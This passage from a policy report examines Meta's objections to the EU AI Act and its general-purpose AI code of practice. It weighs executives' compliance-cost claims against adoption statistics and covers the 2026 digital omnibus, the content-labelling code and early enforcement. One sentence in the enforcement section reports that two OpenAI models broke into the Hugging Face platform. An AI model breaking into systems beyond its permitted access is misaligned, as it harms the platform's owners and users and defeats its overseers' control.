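These complaints are all about the Act, and they are poor reasons for rejecting the Code, which fills in some of the missing detail. For example, under the Code companies must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. The Code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report of a serious incident, depending on the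 harm. Elsewhere in the same submission Meta criticised "rigid, technical prescriptions", so more detail was unlikely to satisfy it.

A better argument, which Kaplan did not spell out, is that signing gives a company less certainty than the Commission's language suggests. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that it gives no presumption of conformity. A company could follow every measure and the Commission could still find that it had broken the law. But Meta has even less certainty without the Code, because it has the same duties and no agreed method of showing that it has met them.

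### Kaplan's second ground: measures beyond the Act

This ground fails for the transparency chapter. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapter's documentation form covers the information that Article 53(1)(a) and (b) already require.

The copyright chapter goes slightly further than the text of the Act. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The rule against pirated material fits that requirement well, because the EU's exception for text and data mining covers only works the developer can lawfully access. Companies that sign also commit to reducing the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to providing a contact for complaints. Article 53 mentions neither, though both could reasonably form part of a copyright policy.

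Kaplan's case is strongest on safety. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not say that outsiders must do it. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". The first draft of the Code nevertheless called for testing by the AI Office and other outside evaluators. The Decoder noted that the Act did not provide for this. Appendix 3.5 of the final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still requires independent external evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

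The Code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. Article 55 does not mention such forecasts, and a company might well consider them commercially sensitive. Another measure asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", which Article 55 does not mention either.

"Far beyond" is still an exaggeration. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which would be hard without a written process for deciding which risks are acceptable. Recital 114 lists risk-management policies and governance processes as examples. Meta had also accepted the basic idea when it published its own Frontier AI Framework, with risk thresholds for its most advanced models, the day before Kaplan's February speech.

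The Commission's position that the Code adds nothing to the Act is also too simple. It is formally correct because nobody has to sign, but if the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to compare their measures with the Code, the extra provisions put some pressure on them too. Meta could reasonably object to that. There is a good argument for external testing, since a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe, but lawmakers could have made it compulsory in the Act and did not.

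Even a sound objection to the safety chapter would not explain why Meta rejected the whole Code. Companies can sign individual chapters and lose the benefits only for the ones they leave out. Meta could have signed the transparency chapter, which adds little to what the Act already requires. In its October submission, Meta asked the EU to delete Chapter V of the Act, which contains all the duties for general-purpose models, and said that guidance could not solve the chapter's structural problems. This suggests that Meta refused to sign any of the Code because it objected to Chapter V itself, an objection that no version of the Code could have met.

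### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had said the day before that it would sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

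By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI. The signatories include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Pleias, which have all released open-weight models. Their signatures are evidence against Kaplan's claim that the Code creates unnecessary hurdles for open developers, although the smaller companies may never have to apply the safety chapter, which contains the heaviest commitments.

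Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had urged every provider to sign the Code when it came out. She called it "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", IAPP reported. The Commission told companies that declined that they would still have to prove they complied with the Act. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, though by then it had accepted a separate EU code on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

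## December 2025 to late 2026: Pancini on compliance costs and the delay of the Act

Pancini gave the fullest known account of his views on the AI Act at a Euronews debate in Brussels on simplifying EU digital law. Meta paid for and controlled the report of the debate, which is partner content dated 18 December 2025. He argued that the Act's risks and compliance costs were discouraging companies from using AI. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept the chapter on general-purpose models, which Meta most wanted to remove.

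### What Pancini said

Pancini gave one concrete example of a badly designed rule, the EU's battery regulation. He said it was written for traditional consumer devices and did not suit the design and engineering of wearables. He called this "a clash between the vision of the industry and of the regulators".

Meta has a direct interest in the regulation because it sells AI glasses with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. The regulation, adopted in 2023, requires that users be able to remove and replace the batteries in most portable devices from February 2027. Replaceable batteries are difficult to fit in a thin spectacle frame, but they would let people keep their glasses when the battery wears out. The rule would apply equally to electronic glasses with no AI in them, so the example is not evidence for or against the AI Act.

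Pancini also complained that EU laws together created "a burden of risk and complexity" that made it hard for companies to innovate or thrive. According to the article, he objected to the AI Act's practical effect on the use of AI, not to its values. He warned that it was stifling innovation by creating undue risk for companies that wanted to adopt the technology. The article cites a statistic that only 15 per cent of EU companies with more than 10 people used AI in 2024. He said the problem was causing European industry to lag behind and that the cost of compliance was "part of it", which is a more modest claim than calling the Act the main reason.

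He made a similarly modest proposal that policymakers "take a step back" and check whether the laws they had passed achieved the goals and addressed the fears behind them. He ended by warning that there would be "no economy left to regulate" unless Europeans "fall in love with the future", and that Europe could become "a beautiful museum".

The other two panellists mostly agreed with him. Audrey Scozzaro Ferrazzini, who runs government affairs at the chipmaker Qualcomm, said her company could prepare for a law before its text was final, but that not everyone had a team of lawyers. She also thought the Act's short deadlines risked rushing important technical work. She wanted to remove some red tape for large and small companies without waiving fundamental rights.

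Štěpán Černý, the Czech ambassador to the EU, said that simplification was not deregulation and that nobody wanted "a business environment with zero rules or enforcement". He partly blamed national governments, which apply EU law differently and leave the courts to resolve the differences. The article names no panellist from a regulator, a trade union or a consumer group, so the panel was unlikely to ask Pancini for evidence that the Act had reduced the use of AI.

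### Did the Act keep companies from using AI?

The article's 15 per cent figure is slightly too high for 2024, when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 per cent of EU companies with at least 10 workers used AI, up from 8 per cent in 2023. The figure rose to about 20 per cent in 2025. Eurostat published that result a week before the article appeared, so the article used an old figure that made adoption look slower than it was.

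The Act can hardly have caused the 2024 figure directly, because national statistical offices collect most of the data in the first half of the year, before the Act was in force. Adoption then rose by 6.5 percentage points in the year when companies had the most reason to worry about the Act. Adoption might have risen faster without the Act, but nothing in the trend suggests that.

Differences between countries also point to other causes. In 2024, about 28 per cent of companies in Denmark used AI, compared with about 3 per cent in Romania, although both countries faced the same Act. Adoption was also low in the United States, which had no AI Act. The US Census Bureau found that about 5 per cent of American businesses were using AI in early 2024, though this figure isn't directly comparable because the bureau asked a narrower question and included the smallest firms.

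A better argument for Pancini is that companies may have delayed adopting AI because they anticipated the Act. Lawmakers had been working on it since 2021, so a company choosing recruitment software in early 2024 could have known that the system would probably count as high-risk, and might sensibly have waited to see what the rules required. However, this would mainly affect high-risk uses. Eurostat finds that companies most often use AI for marketing, sales and administration, and the Act places few or no specific duties on most of these uses. A company still has to work out which category its system belongs to, and for a small firm without a lawyer that may be the main burden.

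Business surveys give Pancini some support. Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed European businesses for the Commission in early 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Difficulty in hiring people with the right skills was named as a barrier to AI by 57 per cent, while 52 per cent named the cost of adopting it and 29 per cent named regulatory obstacles. In Eurostat's more recent surveys, companies that considered AI and decided against it most often say they lack the expertise, but many also mention unclear legal consequences. Regulation is therefore a concern for some companies, although this includes data protection and liability as well as the AI Act.

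Meta has offered more evidence than Pancini did. In March 2026 it answered a Commission consultation on the "digital fitness check", a review of the EU's digital laws as a whole. The submission, Meta (2026), cites a survey by ACT, a trade association for app developers, in which European AI developers were 34 per cent more likely than American ones to report regulatory delays. This difference is relative, so if 30 per cent of American developers had reported delays, the European figure would be about 40 per cent. The survey covers companies that develop AI products, whereas Pancini was talking about companies that want to use them.

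The submission's main figure for the cost of the AI Act has the same limitation. Meta says the Commission projected up to €330,000 per high-risk product just for setting up a quality management system. That figure is the top of a range for companies that have no such system yet. Providers must set up the system, though deployers might pay part of the cost through higher prices.

Meta also reports that the Dutch communications company Bird blamed the AI Act, along with employment law, for its decision to move operations out of Europe in 2025. Bird's case is evidence that the Act can influence a company's plans before most of its provisions apply. But it is one company's account of its own decision, and is weak evidence of how many others reacted the same way.

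### The combined burden of EU law

The article says that companies deal with more than 250 regulators and 80 digital laws adopted in five years, but it gives no source and does not attribute the numbers to Pancini. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave similar figures in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across all member states. The numbers differ, so the article may have used another source. Either way, a count of regulators across 27 countries greatly overstates how many any one company deals with.

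Pancini's broader complaint about the combined burden of overlapping rules is more convincing than his claim about the AI Act. A company that trains a recruitment tool on personal data may have to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR and employment law, and separate authorities may interpret them. Meta's submission quotes a 2026 literature review in which Martin and von Grafenstein found "overwhelmingly" negative evidence on how the GDPR affects innovation. They report that, in surveys, many companies had abandoned innovations or decided not to pursue them, especially in AI. Their review supports Pancini on the combined burden but attributes much of the harm to the GDPR, which is years older than the AI Act.

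Meta's submission lists eight cases in which it says European rules delayed, weakened or removed its products, such as the late launch of Meta AI and the withdrawal of political advertising. Meta attributes these to data protection, competition and advertising rules, or to regulatory uncertainty in general, and none of the descriptions mentions the AI Act.

The submission also uses investment figures to show that regulation is holding Europe back. Between 2020 and 2025, it says, AI received 34 per cent of €1.33 trillion in American venture capital but only 18 per cent of €252 billion in the EU. The tenfold gap has two parts:

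(1,330 / 252) × (34 / 18) ≈ 5.3 × 1.9 ≈ 10

The AI Act cannot explain the larger factor, 5.3, which is the difference in venture capital for companies of every kind. It might have contributed to the smaller factor, 1.9, which reflects how much investors favoured AI over other sectors, but the period starts more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act.

### The digital omnibus

Negotiators agreed on the AI part of the omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

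The most important change for business was the delay. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that problems with technical standards contributed to the delay. Companies could not easily prepare for requirements while the standards for meeting them were unfinished. This problem was closer to Ferrazzini's complaint about deadlines than to Pancini's claim about adoption.

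Stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption for existing systems helps companies that want to buy one now, but job applicants may face older recruitment software for years without the Act's protections, and providers have a reason to launch before December 2027.

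Other changes reduce the compliance burden more directly. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. AI that only improves a product's performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery now falls largely under its own sector's rules instead of the Act. These changes address part of Pancini's concern about cost, but they are not the general review he asked for.

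The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, but they welcomed its new ban on apps that generate nude images of real people. The conservative ECR group abstained because it thought the changes did too little to simplify the law and support AI, and the liberal Renew group also wanted more simplification. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions, including European Digital Rights, had warned that the whole omnibus package would roll back digital rights to an unprecedented extent.

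The new law also changed who supervises Meta. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI integrated into very large online platforms. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* lists exceptions in which national authorities keep control, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

Most of Meta's consumer AI will therefore have a single supervisor under the Act. Meta had asked for this in its March submission, where it argued that companies working across the EU need one enforcer. The change should spare Meta the kind of conflicts between national authorities that it faced under the GDPR. But the omnibus also clarifies the AI Office's power to carry out inspections and lets it recover its costs from companies that break the rules.

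### Meta's response: a longer pause

Meta called the omnibus inadequate while lawmakers were still negotiating it. In its March submission, the company asked for a "comprehensive pause" on upcoming implementation and enforcement of the AI Act. It also wanted the EU to reconsider the chapter on general-purpose models and to narrow the high-risk category to exclude routine tools for translation or scheduling. These demands go well beyond Pancini's call to step back and review the law, and the submission does not attribute them to him.

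The case for pausing the high-risk rules was strong as long as the standards were missing. Meta also had a point that governments were unprepared, since 19 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Neither argument justifies pausing the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises those models, providers' duties had applied since August 2025, and providers could follow a detailed code of practice.

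Reinisch made a less specific version of the case at Meta's Brussels symposium on 24 March 2026. He called simplification the right goal but said current efforts were "not yet ambitious enough". He complained that the people asked to reform the rules were often the ones who had just written them. He saw Europe's problem as "a relevance crisis" more than a lack of technological sovereignty, and said Europe should build on its strengths in science, design and engineering.

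Reinisch did not mention the AI Act by name. His one example of a harmful rule was again the replaceable battery, and he ended by saying he hoped Europeans could "fall in love with the future again". The overlap with Pancini's remarks is consistent with Helseth's account that positions are agreed within the company. In these two public appearances about AI and regulation, neither man gave an example of a product that the AI Act had blocked.

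### The code on labelling AI-generated content

Meta was more cooperative about the Act's transparency rules, which also require deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text. On 28 July 2026, five days before these duties began to apply, Meta announced that it would sign the voluntary code on how to meet them.

According to PPC Land (2026), providers that sign the code must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free tool for detecting their output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the Act's marking requirement.

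In the company's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented the decision as a continuation of work Meta had been doing since February 2024. He also warned that a growing number of labels would overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. Google had signed a few days earlier with a similar warning.

De Biase concluded that Meta had evidently become convinced that the European approach was intelligent, but the announcement does not support such a strong reading. Meta would have had to mark its content anyway, and signing gave it a recognised way to show that it complied. Signing was also consistent with its earlier refusal, which covered only the separate code for general-purpose models. The decision does show that Meta can accept detailed technical rules when they fit work it is already doing.

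As of 18 November, Meta was among the 103 signatories of the code's section for providers, but not among the 219 signatories of its section for deployers, which covers visible labels (European Commission, 2026). Meta has therefore committed to marking what its AI systems generate, but not to the code's rules on how deployers should label deepfakes for the public.

### Enforcement since August 2026

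The omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

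Some lawmakers wanted the AI Office to be more active. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he had called on the office to use its powers.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at providers that had not joined voluntary talks with the office or published the required summary of their training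 data.

Whether Meta received a request for information is unconfirmed. It would be a natural candidate because it is a large developer that refused to sign the code for general-purpose models, but such a request would not be an accusation. No fine or formal proceeding against Meta under the AI Act is known as of early December 2026. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in July, over the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, was made under the Digital Services Act.

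The Commission is also preparing for longer investigations. Its draft rules, described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Meta could therefore be fined years after an infringement, even if the office moves slowly at first.

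Pancini has made no known public comment on the omnibus as adopted or on this first round of enforcement.
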